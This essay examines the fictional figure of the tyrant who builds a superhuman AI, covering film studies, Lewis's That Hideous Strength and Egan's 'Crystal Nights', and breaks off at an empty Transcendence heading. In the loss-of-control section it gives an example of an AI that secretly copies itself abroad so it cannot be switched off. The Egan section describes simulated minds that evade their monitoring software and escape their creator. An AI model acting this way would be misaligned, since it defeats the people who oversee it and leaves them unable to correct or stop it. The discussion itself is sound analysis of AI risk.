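# The AI-building tyrant in fiction, and what such stories do to public expectations of AI risk

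## The AI-building tyrant: who he is and how often he appears

The AI-building tyrant is a recurring character type in novels, films and television series. He builds or commissions a superhuman mind in order to live forever, become something like a god, or rule over other people. This mind is usually a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Sometimes he means to become that mind himself through mind uploading, which is copying his own mind into a computer so that it keeps running after his body fails.

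Scholars differ on how much such characters matter outside the cinema. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, argued that what people imagine about AI, however far it is from the real technology, can influence how they develop, deploy and regulate it. Weingart (2006), who had analysed 222 films about scientists, was more cautious in *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film*. He wrote that researchers know next to nothing about how films affect people's opinions of science, and that nobody should assume that watching a story leads directly to believing it. These positions are compatible, since Cave and Dihal claim that an effect is possible and Weingart asks for evidence of one. Anyone looking for that evidence has to decide first which character they mean.

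### Three motives

A character can easily want endless life, godhood or empire without wanting the other two. He may want endless life only for himself. He may crave godhood, the standing of a creator or of a being above other people, without any interest in governing. He may also want empire, which means obedience, while expecting to die at a normal age.

Nathan Bateman, the search-engine billionaire in *Ex Machina* (2014), is driven almost entirely by the godhood motive. A visiting programmer remarks that making a conscious machine would belong to the history of gods, and Nathan later misquotes him as having called Nathan a god. He shows no sign of wanting to run a country, and his own robots stab him to death. *Transcendence* (2014) combines the motives of endless life and rule. Its dying scientist survives as a machine, which then takes control of the people around it. C. S. Lewis's novel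 *That Hideous Strength* (1945) has all three motives.

Because the definition depends on what the person wants, it excludes some famous films about tyrannical machines. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Forbin, an American scientist who never sought to rule, builds a computer to run his country's nuclear defences, and the computer makes itself ruler of the world. But Paula Murphy, who examined more than 50 films about AI and summarised the work in The Conversation (2024), sees Colossus as a magnified image of its inventor's arrogant ambition, and a viewer who agrees could count Forbin under godhood. No rule settles such cases, so any count of tyrants would depend on the judgement of the person making it.

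### Ancestors

The character is older than computers. Weingart traces him to the alchemist, whose craft stood for the pursuit of riches and immortality, and dates the mad scientist proper from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), because Victor Frankenstein's pride ruins the people around him as well as himself. Victor wants to defeat death and looks forward to the gratitude of a new species that owes him its existence, but he doesn't plan to rule. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, trace the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which divides the motives among several people. Old Rossum tries to make a man to show that God is unnecessary, the engineer who takes over from him wants cheap labour, and the factory's director, Domin, dreams of a humanity that never has to work. Their robots, made of artificial flesh, kill every human but one. Fritz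 Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) comes closest to the modern figure, but splits the role between two men. The inventor Rotwang, who bears "the likeness of the archetypal mad scientist" (*From Mary Shelley to Netflix*), builds a robot, at first to bring back a dead woman whom both he and Joh Fredersen loved. Fredersen, who already owns the city, orders him to give it the face of Maria, a preacher the workers trust, in order to discredit her, but Rotwang uses it to wreck Fredersen's city instead. The definition says "builds or commissions" to include men like Fredersen.

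### Loss of control and human takeover

Researchers who write about the dangers of advanced AI describe two that stories of this kind tend to run together.

Loss of control is the risk that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and that nobody can stop it. Suppose a shipping company puts an AI in charge of its schedules. The AI works out that it will miss its targets if anyone switches it off, so it copies itself to rented computers abroad and hides the copies. No human ordered this or gains from it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert assessment, lists abilities that would make this possible, including evading oversight and executing long-term plans. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, citing the same assessment, notes that regaining control might be expensive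 or even impossible.

Human takeover is the risk that a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize power. For example, a president could replace soldiers and police with machines that he personally controls, and then cancel an election. Human soldiers might have refused an order to fire on the crowd outside the palace, but the machines would carry it out because they work exactly as he wished.

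The distinction matters because reducing one danger can increase the other. An AI that reliably does what its owner wants would do much to prevent loss of control, but it is also what a would-be dictator needs. A contributor to a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the internet forum LessWrong argues that if an AI took over a country on somebody's instructions and then handed him the power, that would be some evidence that AI does obey. But the contributor thinks that anyone who attempted such a coup would probably also make it very easy for disobedient systems to seize power for themselves, since the plotter would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use humans to keep it in check.

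That argument is useful for reading fiction, where tyrants constantly make this bargain. A story depicts human takeover if the tyrant gives the orders once the machine has won, and loss of control if the machine does. A plot can also move from the first to the second, when the machine conquers on the tyrant's behalf and then disposes of him.

### Hopes and the fears that go with them

Cave and Dihal used a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works to identify four hopes for AI, each paired with a fear.

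| Hope | What people want from AI | Paired fear | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | A much longer life | Inhumanity | People lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease | A life free of work | Obsolescence | People become redundant |
| Gratification | The fulfilment of their desires | Alienation | People prefer machines to each other |
| Dominance | Power over others | Uprising | The machine turns on its owners |

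In each pair, the same machine fulfils the hope while its owners control it and brings on the fear when they do not. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal argues that trouble is to be expected because the qualities a machine would need to fulfil people's hopes also leave it free not to. A weapon clever enough to win a war unaided, for example, could also form its own view of the war. Seen this way, the uprising in so many films follows from what the owner asked for, and the writers did not have to add it as a punishment.

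*Scary Robots*, a study of British attitudes to AI by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, describes how people's hopes for AI build on one another. People want to stay alive and healthy, then to be free of drudgery, then to enjoy their free time, and they want power over others to protect all this. The AI-building tyrant goes more or less directly from immortality to dominance. He has little interest in ease and gratification because he is generally rich before the story starts. The AI gives him an endless life, which he must keep defending, and he never has to hand his power to a successor. This is much worse for everyone else than ordinary tyranny, under which people can at least wait for the ruler to die. Such stories also dwell on the fears that accompany those two hopes, namely that he will stop being human or that his machine will rise against him.

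The scheme fits the tyrant imperfectly, though. It has no row for godhood, and its column of fears omits human takeover, because Cave and Dihal paired dominance with a machine that turns on "us" rather than with a person who keeps it. When Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed the British public, their wording had the same slant, since it referred to AI strengthening "our military power". Even so, more respondents felt concerned than excited about that supposed hope, and one explanation they offer is that people might not identify with "their" military. People who expect to be on the receiving end of someone else's dominance see it as a threat. Stories about tyrants take the side of those people, whose view is missing from the table of hopes and fears.

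### What the film study counted

The largest relevant count comes from *Who Makes AI?* (2023), by Cave, Dihal and two other Cambridge researchers. They began with 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and found AI in 142 of them, released between 1920 and 2020. Of these, 86 clearly showed or mentioned somebody who had made the AI, with 116 makers in total.

About four in ten of the films (56 of 142) do not clearly identify anyone, on screen or in dialogue, as the machine's maker, so they are unlikely to feature a tyrant who built it to rule the world. Similarly, specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* felt that "invisible programmers" were typical of popular stories about AI.

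The team coded 107 of the 116 makers (92 percent) as male: 88 men, 10 male robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and 9 corporations with men in charge. The earliest woman to make an AI in the collection is Frau Farbissina, who works for Dr. Evil in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers*. The researchers coded 38 makers as geniuses, 37 of them male, and 14 as child prodigies. A corporation produced the AI in 32 films, and in 10 of these no individual scientist was in charge. A military organisation produced it in another 10 films.

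Six male makers use AI to create copies or artificially intelligent versions of themselves, which is the category most directly related to endless life. Nine more use it to replace someone they have lost, and five to create an ideal lover. (These add up to 20, but the team's total is 19, perhaps because one maker fits two categories.) Six out of 116 is about 5 percent, which doesn't measure how many makers want to live forever, because a man can copy himself out of vanity or to have an assistant, and a man who hopes an AI will cure his disease makes no copy.

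The figures give even less evidence of characters seeking godhood. The team's report has a heading about "the god complex", and in the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, Kerry McInerney, one of the four researchers, describes "the god complex of returning the dead to life or constructing obedient women". The phrase is therefore an interpretation of what bereaved and lovelorn characters are doing, and the underlying figure is a count of replacements, lovers and copies.

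The team did not code whether AI makers seek empire, and their report gives no count of makers who seek power or whom the film presents as villains. *Who makes AI?*, the version in the journal *Public Understanding of Science*, tested the hypothesis that women are scarce among AI researchers on screen, so the omission is hardly a fault. But readers can't treat the 38 geniuses or the 32 corporate films as a count of tyrants. For example, Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man* and one of the team's case studies, is a male genius who runs a company, but he spends his films saving people.

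Other collections of films leave the same gap. Peiro and colleagues sorted 113 films by whether the AI is a helper or an enemy, and an individual or a system, which reveals little about the person behind it. *Of power maniacs and unethical geniuses* (Weingart, Muhl and Pansegrau, 2003) draws on 222 films. Weingart reports on the scientists' characters but doesn't count those who want to rule. He found that many were "good" or "benevolent", and he describes the ambivalent ones as ambitious, easily manipulated, and idealistic at first but increasingly willing to break ethical rules for new knowledge. The data do show one of the tyrant's habits, secrecy. A fifth of the films portray science as secret work in a private basement, and robotics was the most secretive field, just ahead of chemistry. However, the team chose films partly by availability, students did most of the coding, and Weingart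 warns against treating the percentages as representative.

So the tyrant's share of AI films is unknown. The Cambridge figures suggest a ceiling of about 60 percent (86 of 142), but that count includes every harmless or heroic maker, so the true share must be well below it. The figures also stop at 2020, before the run of tech-founder villains in the films of 2025 and 2026, and they exclude novels and television.

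## Immortality and the throne of the universe: C. S. Lewis's That Hideous Strength (1945)

The superhuman mind in C. S. Lewis's novel is the severed head of a murderer, not a computer, and scientists keep it functioning with tubes, pumps and chemicals. Smilde's *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis, That Hideous Strength* dates the writing of the book to 1943, when electronic computers barely existed. Yet the novel already contains almost everything found in later stories about AI-building tyrants. A well-funded organisation with a respectable public purpose is secretly trying to free the mind from the body. It promises endless life to a chosen few, who expect to rule everyone else but end up taking orders from the thing they built.

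### The institute and its recruit

*That Hideous Strength* (Lewis, 1945) is set in Edgestow, a small English university town, shortly after the war. The National Institute of Co-ordinated Experiments (N.I.C.E.) has moved in with its own police. Publicly, it works on housing, vaccination and curing cancer. Its official director, Jules, is a figurehead, and the real orders come from someone the senior staff call the Head.

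Mark Studdock, a young sociologist at one of the town's colleges, joins N.I.C.E. because he badly wants to be an insider. Early in the book, he feels intense pleasure when a senior colleague says "we" in a way that includes him. At Belbury, the institute's headquarters, he finds that every inner circle has a smaller one inside it, and he has to do more to enter each one. N.I.C.E. engineers a riot in Edgestow, and Mark, who by then is enjoying the work, writes it up for the newspapers so that the government will follow "public opinion" and hand the town to the institute's police.

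So N.I.C.E. is attempting an old-fashioned human takeover, which needs many willing people. A ruler with obedient machines could do without Mark, but the institute has to flatter and frighten him, and Lewis spends much of the novel on how it does so.

The Head belongs to François Alcasan, a distinguished radiologist guillotined for poisoning his wife. Mark's wife, Jane, has dreams that turn out to be true. In the first, a visitor to Alcasan's cell makes him an offer that frightens him more than his death sentence does. In a later one, she sees the Head. The top of the skull is gone, the brain has swollen out of it under a thin wrapping, and tubes run from the neck into the wall. In the next room, an attendant watches a wall of dials while the operator adjusts the air and the fluid. The novel never makes clear how this amounts to immortality. In *Auld Hornie, F.R.S.*, the geneticist J. B.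 S. Haldane (1946) complained that he saw no reason why a severed head supplied with blood should outlive an ordinary one.

### What Filostrato and Straik offer

Mark learns the secret on an evening when he is in trouble with the deputy director, Wither, for declining an invitation to bring Jane to live at Belbury. Filostrato, the Italian professor who looks after the Head, sits next to Mark at dinner and then takes him upstairs.

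Over dinner Filostrato explains why he has just ordered some beech trees cut down. He would like metal trees, with mechanical birds that sing at the press of a switch. He argues that whatever people call dirt comes from living things. Human beings are living things too, but organic life has no further use now that it has produced mind. People should therefore learn to keep their brains going with less and less body, and to reproduce without sex. He draws a political conclusion from this before he mentions living forever. Peasants prefer to work with geldings and oxen because stallions and bulls are hard to control, and a humanity that had given up sex would be "finally governable".

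Upstairs, Filostrato shows Mark the full moon. He says a great race lives beneath its surface, and its masters keep their minds alive artificially while their common people still breed and die. He adds that the race is wiping out the last savages on the far side. When Mark asks how anybody could know this, Filostrato puts him off, saying that the Head has many sources of information.

Filostrato goes on to say that the institute's true purpose is to conquer death. Straik, a fanatical clergyman, then comes in, and Filostrato explains who is to live forever. At first the power will belong to "a small number" of selected men. Mark assumes that everybody else will get it later, but Filostrato says the number will then shrink to one. Alcasan is only a first sketch, and the finished ruler could be someone else. "It may be you. It may be me." This promises Mark almost nothing, since only one of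 the selected men can become the ruler and the rest will presumably be his subjects. But it works on a man like Mark, who has spent his career trying to get into smaller and smaller circles.

Straik describes the same plan in religious language. He says that Mark will be present at "the creation of God Almighty", and that a man, or a being made by man, will ascend the throne of the universe. Mark objects that he doesn't believe in God. Filostrato asks whether the lack of a God in the past means that there will be none in the future. The two men support the project for different reasons. Filostrato is disgusted by bodies and wants to be rid of them, while Straik wants something to worship. Both expect the project to end in absolute rule.

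In the worst part of the plan, mentioned almost as an aside, Filostrato says that the institute can make the dead live "whether they wish it or not" and will make the second life pleasant for some people and less pleasant for others. Straik adds that this gives God the power of eternal reward and punishment. Death frees a prisoner from an ordinary tyrant, but this one could bring him back. The wish to defeat death has serious defenders, but Filostrato treats immortality as something a ruler gives or inflicts.

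Mark agrees to meet the Head. He has been drinking, he is afraid of what they will do if he refuses, and he hopes that things will somehow be all right in the morning. He is also a little thrilled to share such a big secret.

### Some men's power over other men

Filostrato tells Mark that talk of Man's power over Nature is for the rabble, and that it really means "the power of some men over other men with Nature as the instrument". Lewis had written this sentence, almost word for word, as a warning in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), a set of three lectures, but Filostrato takes it as a plan. In the novel's preface, Lewis says that the story has the same serious point behind it as the lectures.

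In the lectures, Lewis supports this claim with three examples: the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Anyone who can pay may use an aeroplane, but its owners or makers can refuse him. People can also use aeroplanes to bomb him and the wireless to feed him propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over people not yet born, who have no say in it. Lewis insists that he is not complaining about misuse, which better morals could cure. He also thinks public ownership would not solve the problem, because governments would still have power over their people.

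He then considers the effect of time. Each generation shapes the next, but the next can rebel, which limits what any planner can do. If one generation learned to shape its descendants' characters exactly as it liked, by eugenics and a perfected psychology, everyone born afterwards would be its subject, and within that generation the power would belong to "a few hundreds of men". In the lectures, people suffer under the decisions of planners who have died. The novel makes this worse, because Filostrato's ruler would still be alive to deal with any rebellion himself.

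This goes too far as a claim about all technology. A vaccinated child depends on whoever made the vaccine, but nobody uses it to rule her, and she is freer than she would be with smallpox. Lewis says that he does not wish to disparage what is really beneficial. The argument is much stronger for the technologies that interest N.I.C.E., those that change what people are or determine who dies, because a few people can control them and their subjects cannot easily undo the results. In a 1959 letter quoted by Religion & Liberty Online, Lewis wrote that would-be masters secure obedience by "offering deliverance from our dominant fear", as Filostrato does when he offers deliverance from death.

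### Who speaks through the Head

Lewis then argues in the lectures that the people who shape everyone else, whom he calls the Conditioners, are not masters either. Because they can produce any conscience they like in other people, they come to see conscience as just another product and can no longer use it to decide what to produce. They are left with their impulses, which depend on such things as heredity, digestion and the weather. Lewis calls this a "magician's bargain", in which people give up their souls for power and become "slaves and puppets" of whatever received their souls.

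A philosopher could object to this step because knowing where a belief came from does not oblige anybody to drop it. A Conditioner who understood how people learn to hate cruelty might go on hating it. Lewis answers that the Conditioner could do so only through confusion, since his own sense of duty is one of the things in question. Only someone who already believes that values are nothing but conditioning would find this convincing.

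In the novel, devils, rather than digestion and the weather, influence the institute's leaders. Filostrato, who built the apparatus, believes that he has kept Alcasan's mind alive and that it is growing wiser, but the voice belongs to intelligences that the innermost members call Macrobes. Orwell (1945) noted in *The Scientists Take Over* that only the inmost circle knows of the institute's contact with evil spirits. Wither and his colleague Frost know roughly what they are serving and serve it anyway.

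Lewis foreshadows this. Before the chief of the institute's police sees the Head, Filostrato warns her not to argue or even say yes, because the Head will assume that she obeys. Filostrato himself doesn't think it important to bring Jane to Belbury, but he presses Mark to do it because the Head insists. His account of the moon apparently comes from the Head as well. At the end the Head demands another head, and Wither and Straik cut off Filostrato's.

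The plot thus moves from human takeover towards loss of control, but it matches the modern risk only loosely. Nobody at N.I.C.E. made the Macrobes, which were hostile long before Filostrato gave them a way to speak, so the novel does not show how a machine might acquire aims that its makers did not intend. It is more instructive about the people at N.I.C.E., who believe that their adviser is wiser than they are, forbid anyone to argue with it, and take their facts from it. People in that position could not find out whether it was still working for them.

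Some recent readers connect the book directly with AI. Mere Orthodoxy (2026) compares the institute's faith in technical power with the current habit of responding to the dangers of AI by building more AI. Lademann-Priemer (2024), in *C.S. Lewis' Roman That Hideous Strength und die Gefahren des Transhumanismus*, argues that AI has given new momentum to the older transhumanism that Lewis attacked.

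### Orwell's objection

George Orwell's review appeared on 16 August 1945, the day the novel came out. He found nothing outrageously improbable in a conspiracy of scientists to conquer the world, and pointed to the atomic bomb, which the United States had first used ten days earlier. He wrote that plenty of people had such dreams of power, and that the means of realising them were in sight. But he disliked the magic. He thought it was not integral to the story, strained belief, and settled the outcome in advance, because a reader who learns that God is fighting the Devil knows who will win.

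He was right about the outcome. The good characters, a small household led by a man called Ransom, mostly wait and obey, while angels and the wizard Merlin defeat the institute. At a banquet in Belbury the guests lose the power of speech, animals from the laboratories kill many of them, and, as Mere Orthodoxy recounts, Ransom's tame bear eats the Head. Readers would learn very little from this about how a country might stop such an institute.

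But the supernatural matters more to the plot than Orwell allowed. Without the spirits, Filostrato and his friends would be men trying to seize power, and no one would be using them. The plot depends on something behind the Head with purposes of its own, a role that a machine fills in many later stories.

### Haldane's charge and Lewis's answer

Haldane, a Marxist and geneticist, attacked the novel and its two predecessors in 1946. Smilde notes that one of Haldane's own essays had inspired the novelist Olaf Stapledon, whose work prompted Lewis to write science fiction, partly because its philosophy repelled him.

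Haldane thought that Lewis slandered scientists. He wrote that the trilogy has one decent scientist, whom the devil-worshippers murder before the reader gets to know him. He countered that very few scientists of note outside Germany and Italy had become fascists, compared with a much larger share of clergymen, lawyers and writers. He took Lewis's message to be that applying science to human affairs can only lead to hell. He predicted that the books would do nothing to discourage atomic bombs, but would influence the public and politicians in ways that made it harder to organise the world's food supply or set health standards for housing. He also accused Lewis of favouring theocracy, and said his main objection was that Lewis attacked "my species" by crediting human goodness to God and human evil to the Devil.

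Lewis drafted a reply but did not publish it. According to Lewisiana's *A Scientist Strikes Back*, the last page or two are missing, and the rest first appeared in 1966, after both men had died. In the reply, Lewis argued that his target was "scientism", not science. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015) quotes his definition of scientism as the belief that the survival of our species is the supreme moral end, to be pursued even if we lose pity, happiness and freedom. He added that civil servants had more reason than scientists to feel libelled.

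The death of Hingest, the decent scientist who tries to leave N.I.C.E. and is killed for it, partly answers the charge, because it suggests that Lewis did distinguish between science and the institute. Haldane half conceded the point when he said that Frost and Wither talked less like scientists than like public relations officers for big business. His accusation of theocracy also fails in the form he gave it. Lewis wrote, "I believe in God, but I detest theocracy", in a passage that the Independent Institute quotes. His reason was that every government consists of mere men. Even Ransom, who praises obedience at length, tells Jane that people need equal rights to protect them from one another's greed.

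The definition of scientism fits Weston, the physicist in the earlier books who wants to colonise Mars, but not Filostrato, who cares nothing for the human species and says that "Man" is only a word. Lewis had also blurred the line between science and scientism. *The Abolition of Man* concedes that science might supply the cure, but it calls magic and science twins and warns that many a "mild-eyed scientist in pince-nez" means, in the long run, the same as the rulers of Nazi Germany.

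The reply does not answer Haldane's practical complaint either. In the novel, housing and vaccination are a front for the Head, and no public scheme turns out to be what it claims. A reader could finish the book more suspicious of food planners without learning which ones to suspect. Haldane pointed to Lewis's large sales, but they do not show that the books changed anyone's mind about food or housing.

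## The billionaire who must be first: Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008)

Daniel Cliff, the technology billionaire in Greg Egan's short story *Crystal Nights* (2008), rules people who live inside a computer. He therefore needs only a very fast machine and one employee willing to run it, whereas Lewis's institute needed its own police, obliging newspapers and a crowd of ambitious men. Egan, an Australian, is perhaps the most rigorous speculative writer in science fiction, along with Ted Chiang, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg*. In this story he works out in detail how a rich man might breed himself an intelligent servant.

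### The job offer

Cliff made his first billion from a social network for children aged three and under. He invites Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation, to dinner in his San Francisco tower and shows her a grey slab five centimetres square. The slab is a processor that computes with light and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Cliff owns the manufacturing process and has no plans to sell the device. He wants Dehghani to use it to create a conscious AI with human abilities, which she has called the goal of her research for fifteen years.

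Dehghani is tempted, but tells him that AI research is a maze and speed alone won't get anyone through it. Cliff proposes to evolve the AI, since evolution produced the only consciousness anyone knows of. She objects that evolution works through failure and death. He says part of her job would be to minimise the suffering, and asks whether she is grateful to exist despite what her ancestors went through. She replies that she is, but that nobody inflicted that suffering on purpose, and humans could not have come about in any other way. Cliff would be choosing to inflict suffering when a more patient approach might work.

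As Dehghani leaves, Cliff tells her that "if I don't do this, someone else will", and that person will have far worse intentions. Real founders of AI companies have given the same reason. She asks how his project would stop such a person. Cliff replies only that this is "a race to decide between Godhood and enslavement" and that the winner will be unstoppable. She leaves in a taxi, and Cliff hires Lucien Crace, who has a doctorate in genetic programming and made his name with a website that finds scientific-sounding excuses for eating badly.

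### Breeding minds by killing them

The crystal runs a simulated planet called Sapphire. Its inhabitants, the Phites, look like crabs and are made of small beads that they can see and rearrange. Two parents make a child by pooling their spare beads and sculpting an infant, partly by copying their own bodies. A Phite can also copy a rival's body, so useful changes spread much faster than among animals on Earth.

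Cliff and Lucien let Sapphire run at high speed until something promising happens, then keep the Phites that caused it and delete the rest. When some blue Phites learn to open up a live pink one and study how it breathes, Cliff keeps the few thousand blues and pinks in that region and erases ten million others. He stores enough information to bring back lost species, and sometimes he rewinds history and tries again.

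Eighteen months in, the Phites can work out what others know but have no language. Cliff and Lucien decide to make language a matter of survival. Lucien blights the main crops and introduces new foods that are hard to get or prepare, such as a clever and vicious prey animal. Most groups starve, and mutated cousins replace them. Cliff considers making starvation quicker, but Lucien points out that a shorter famine would motivate the Phites less. Cliff lets it go on, and hundreds of millions of tribes die.

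When the Phites finally start talking, Cliff reads through an alphabetical list of their topics, in which the only entry under G is grief. He looks at what they say about dead children, parents and friends, and tells Lucien, "No more death."

Cliff's harm to the Phites would be wrong even if he never lost control of them and never ruled a single human being. In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers about his 1994 novel *Permutation City* that he posted a year before the story came out, Egan regretted having let intelligent life evolve in the novel's simulation without considering what that involved. Anyone who really did it, he wrote, would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt", and the resulting AI would have "every right to despise its creators". He objected to breeding and killing millions of beings that could feel, but not to evolving simple programs for specialised tasks.

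The charge depends on whether a Phite can feel anything. Vector's *BSFA nominee*, a collection of reviews and readers' comments on the story, includes a long argument about this. A reader called Abigail argued that animals evolved pain because they have no other way of telling how they are doing, and that a program doesn't need pain because it can check its score. Other readers replied that Egan never gives the Phites a score. They have simulated brains, and they live or die by the physics of their world. One added that a line of code in such a creature would do the job of a nerve cell, and that hunger would arise from millions of those lines together. The replies fit the story better, since Egan refers to the Phites' neural anatomy, but they can't show that a simulated brain would feel anything. Abigail remained unconvinced, so the whole story had no force for her.

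Cliff's own handling of the question is harder to defend. During the famines he tells himself that the Phites' suffering is shallow, like the reflex that pulls a hand from a flame. He changes his mind when he reads the word "grief", but the Phites had presumably mourned before they could talk about it, and until then he had a strong interest in not looking for it. In a 1998 interview with Marisa O'Keeffe, Egan worried that people could make this mistake innocently, by replacing animal experiments with simulations and not noticing that the simulations suffer as much as any lab rat.

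### What Cliff wants from them

Once Cliff makes the Phites immortal, he takes away their ability to have children so that he won't run out of room. Couples go on trying to sculpt infants from beads that no longer hold together, which Egan compares to one stillbirth after another. Cliff can no longer breed the Phites for loyalty, so he starts to select their ideas instead. Software that Lucien calls the Thought Police spreads the beliefs Cliff likes and stops the others from travelling far. When some Phites compose laments for the old life, the software keeps most others from hearing them. Lewis had feared a generation that could shape the minds of everyone born after it. Cliff, who considers himself kind, has that power over an entire people.

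Cliff explains his aims to Primo, a Phite who has built a computer and joked to friends that such a machine might one day contain a world. He enters Sapphire in a Phite body, turns the rain on and off to prove who he is, and admits that he stopped the births. He says he could bring back Primo's parents, but only with a bigger computer. Cliff uses the dead as an inducement, whereas Filostrato planned to raise them to reward or punish them. Cliff tells Primo that the Phites must learn the physics of the human world, build that computer and then "raise me up", because a war is coming among humans and he needs allies. He promises that "side by side, we will rule a thousand worlds."

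So Cliff wants to be both a god and a ruler. He also wants to escape death, though this aim comes up late and he never mentions it to Dehghani. He complains to Primo that he is not immortal and that nobody can improve his brain. Later, watching the Phites master physics, he decides that their next task will be to understand human biology well enough to upload him, "to repay their debt".

Primo asks good questions that Cliff answers poorly. He asks why Cliff didn't wait for a better machine if he needed one, and why he didn't stop time in Sapphire until it was ready or leave the work to his grandchildren. Cliff says he had no choice, and ends by asking how Primo can refuse someone who gave him life.

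### How he loses them

Cliff begins to lose control before he meets Primo. The Thought Police encourage the Phites to improve their own brains, as he wanted, and the improved Phites develop a language that his software can't translate. He freezes Sapphire for six months while a team of linguists tries and fails to decipher it. Because rivals are catching up, he restarts Sapphire rather than leave it frozen, and has the Thought Police persuade some Phites to refuse the improvement and keep using the old language. He hopes the improved Phites will explain themselves to those who refused. From then on he knows only what the Phites choose to translate.

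Cliff next gives the Phites access to the real world. On Sapphire's moon they find a black monolith that lets them operate a laboratory in his basement, where they can move single atoms. Their experiments take hours of human time. Lucien has six atomic physicists, and the Phites have about a thousand times as many. Cliff has forbidden Lucien to slow Sapphire down in case that spoils the work. Primo, now Cliff's informant, says he understands little of what he overhears.

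The Thought Police watch for the escapes Cliff's team has anticipated. They would block any Phites trying to leave through the data link, and raise the alarm if they detected a fusion reaction. Instead, the Phites create a small new universe and pull the crystals they live on into it. The burst of energy catches Cliff in the elevator and burns 60 percent of his body. His physicists can't tell whether the Phites have survived.

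The escape is an unusual case of loss of control. Cliff wanted the Phites to long for children because he expected this to drive them to build his computer. They kept that aim but pursued it without him. They don't try to rule anyone, and Cliff's is the only injury Egan mentions. The story contains no human takeover either, because the thousand worlds remain a plan. Cliff's ambition for power shows in what he tells Dehghani and Primo. The cruelty lies in the erasures, the famines and the lost children, and nearly all of it happens while he is still in control, so a safety engineer who only prevented the escape would have left the Phites under his control.

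In hospital, Cliff decides that Primo has betrayed him, though Primo may not have understood what the others were doing. The insurers are resisting his claim for the crystals. Lucien resigns to study particle physics, expecting that a private universe will one day cost about as much as a private island. Cliff likes the idea and, as he drifts off on painkillers, reflects that he will need workers in his own universe, since "someone has to carry the load".

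### "Someone else will"

The excuse Cliff gives Dehghani is sometimes a good one. Suppose a valley has room for only one dam, and a man with a grudge against the town below is about to build one and flood the town. A neighbour who builds a safe dam first ruins the fishing but saves the town. He is justified because the threat is real and imminent, building first prevents it, losing the fishing matters much less than a flood, and he can control the water behind his own dam.

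Cliff never names anyone with worse intentions than his own. When he checks on his competitors, Sunil Gupta is making money from a search engine, Angela Lindstrom is selling talking likenesses of the dead to their relatives, and Dehghani is teaching robots to play with blocks. Comparable hardware is on its way by the time he meets Primo, so he has some grounds for expecting others to try. But he has also helped to equip the people he says he must beat. The project left him short of cash, so he licensed his manufacturing process, and he ends up assuming that Gupta has a crystal.

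Dehghani questions the weakest part of Cliff's argument. Cliff's project counts in his favour only as far as it lowers the chance that a villain wins, and the villain's wickedness can't make up for a very small reduction. If that chance were 30 percent without Cliff and 25 percent with him, he would have to weigh the starving tribes against five percentage points, yet he talks as if he were preventing the whole disaster. If his licensing deal raised the chance, he would have no benefit to weigh against their suffering. His best reply is that the winner will be unstoppable, so even a small reduction in the risk of permanent slavery could be worth a great deal. But then everyone else has good reason to fear that Cliff will win.

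Every rival can use the same argument. If Gupta learned that Cliff starves thinking creatures and means to rule a thousand worlds, Gupta would have a better case for racing than Cliff has. Once Gupta joined in, Cliff would feel more justified in hurrying. Both could be sincere, and the race would still get faster and more careless. The argument also doesn't help an outsider decide whom to support, since every competitor can make it just as sincerely.

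Cliff also keeps using it as an excuse after the project has started. When he erases ten million Phites, and again when he starves them, he asks himself what choice he had. He tells Primo that he couldn't wait because of the coming war.

The premise that someone worse will take the job if you don't turns out to be true for one person, Dehghani. She turns it down, and Lucien, who is worse, takes it. Had she accepted, she might have talked Cliff out of the famines, since he does overrule Lucien after reading about grief. But she would also have been lending her talent to something she believed nobody had the right to do, and perhaps making it succeed sooner. Egan never explores this. Apart from a passing mention, Dehghani drops out after the first scene, and one of the readers in Vector complained about her absence.

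Egan makes his own opinion plain at the end of the story, when he has Lucien dismiss the war as a fantasy. In a 2009 interview with Russell Blackford, he was amazed at people who wanted to hand the planet to a benign superintelligence so that a hostile one could not enslave them. He granted that a program could rewrite itself until it was practically omnipotent without obviously breaking any law of physics or logic, but he thought people who considered this overwhelmingly likely were just hand-waving. Someone who does consider it likely will find the race more believable than Egan did, but would still have to answer Dehghani.

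### How reviewers read the ending

Most reviewers sided with the Phites. Karen Burnham, whose review Vector reprints, wrote that readers "can't help but cheer" when the Phites find their own way out. She also says that Cliff threatens to destroy them if they refuse to help, but in the story he makes no such threat to Primo. He appeals to gratitude instead, which suits a man who doesn't think of himself as a tyrant. The website Best SF, in the same collection, described the Phites' reach into the outside world as a nightmare, which is how it looks from Cliff's side. Fantastic Reviews (2009) called the story an update of Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" and remarked that the creatures are less deferential than their creator might wish. Publishers Weekly, in *Crystal Nights and Other Stories*, called it a critique of technologists who like the idea of "enslaved creations". Letson (2019),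 in *Russell Letson Reviews The Best of Greg Egan by Greg Egan*, read it as being about the morality of playing god with minds that happen to run in a computer.

The complaints were mostly about Cliff. Burnham doubted that anyone so unstable could run a billion-dollar company, and a reader called Martin thought the character ruined the story. Another reader, Matt, found the last scene slightly glib. He argued that because Cliff learns nothing and starts planning his next universe, he looks like an isolated lunatic, and readers can dismiss the larger questions as problems only a lunatic would cause.

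That is a fair description of Cliff, but it leaves out Lucien, who is sane and still blights the crops, carries out the erasures and argues against a quicker death for the starving. He never believed in the war, and when Cliff asks why he worked on the project, he says, "You paid me. Extremely well."

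## A dying scientist becomes the machine: Transcendence (2014)

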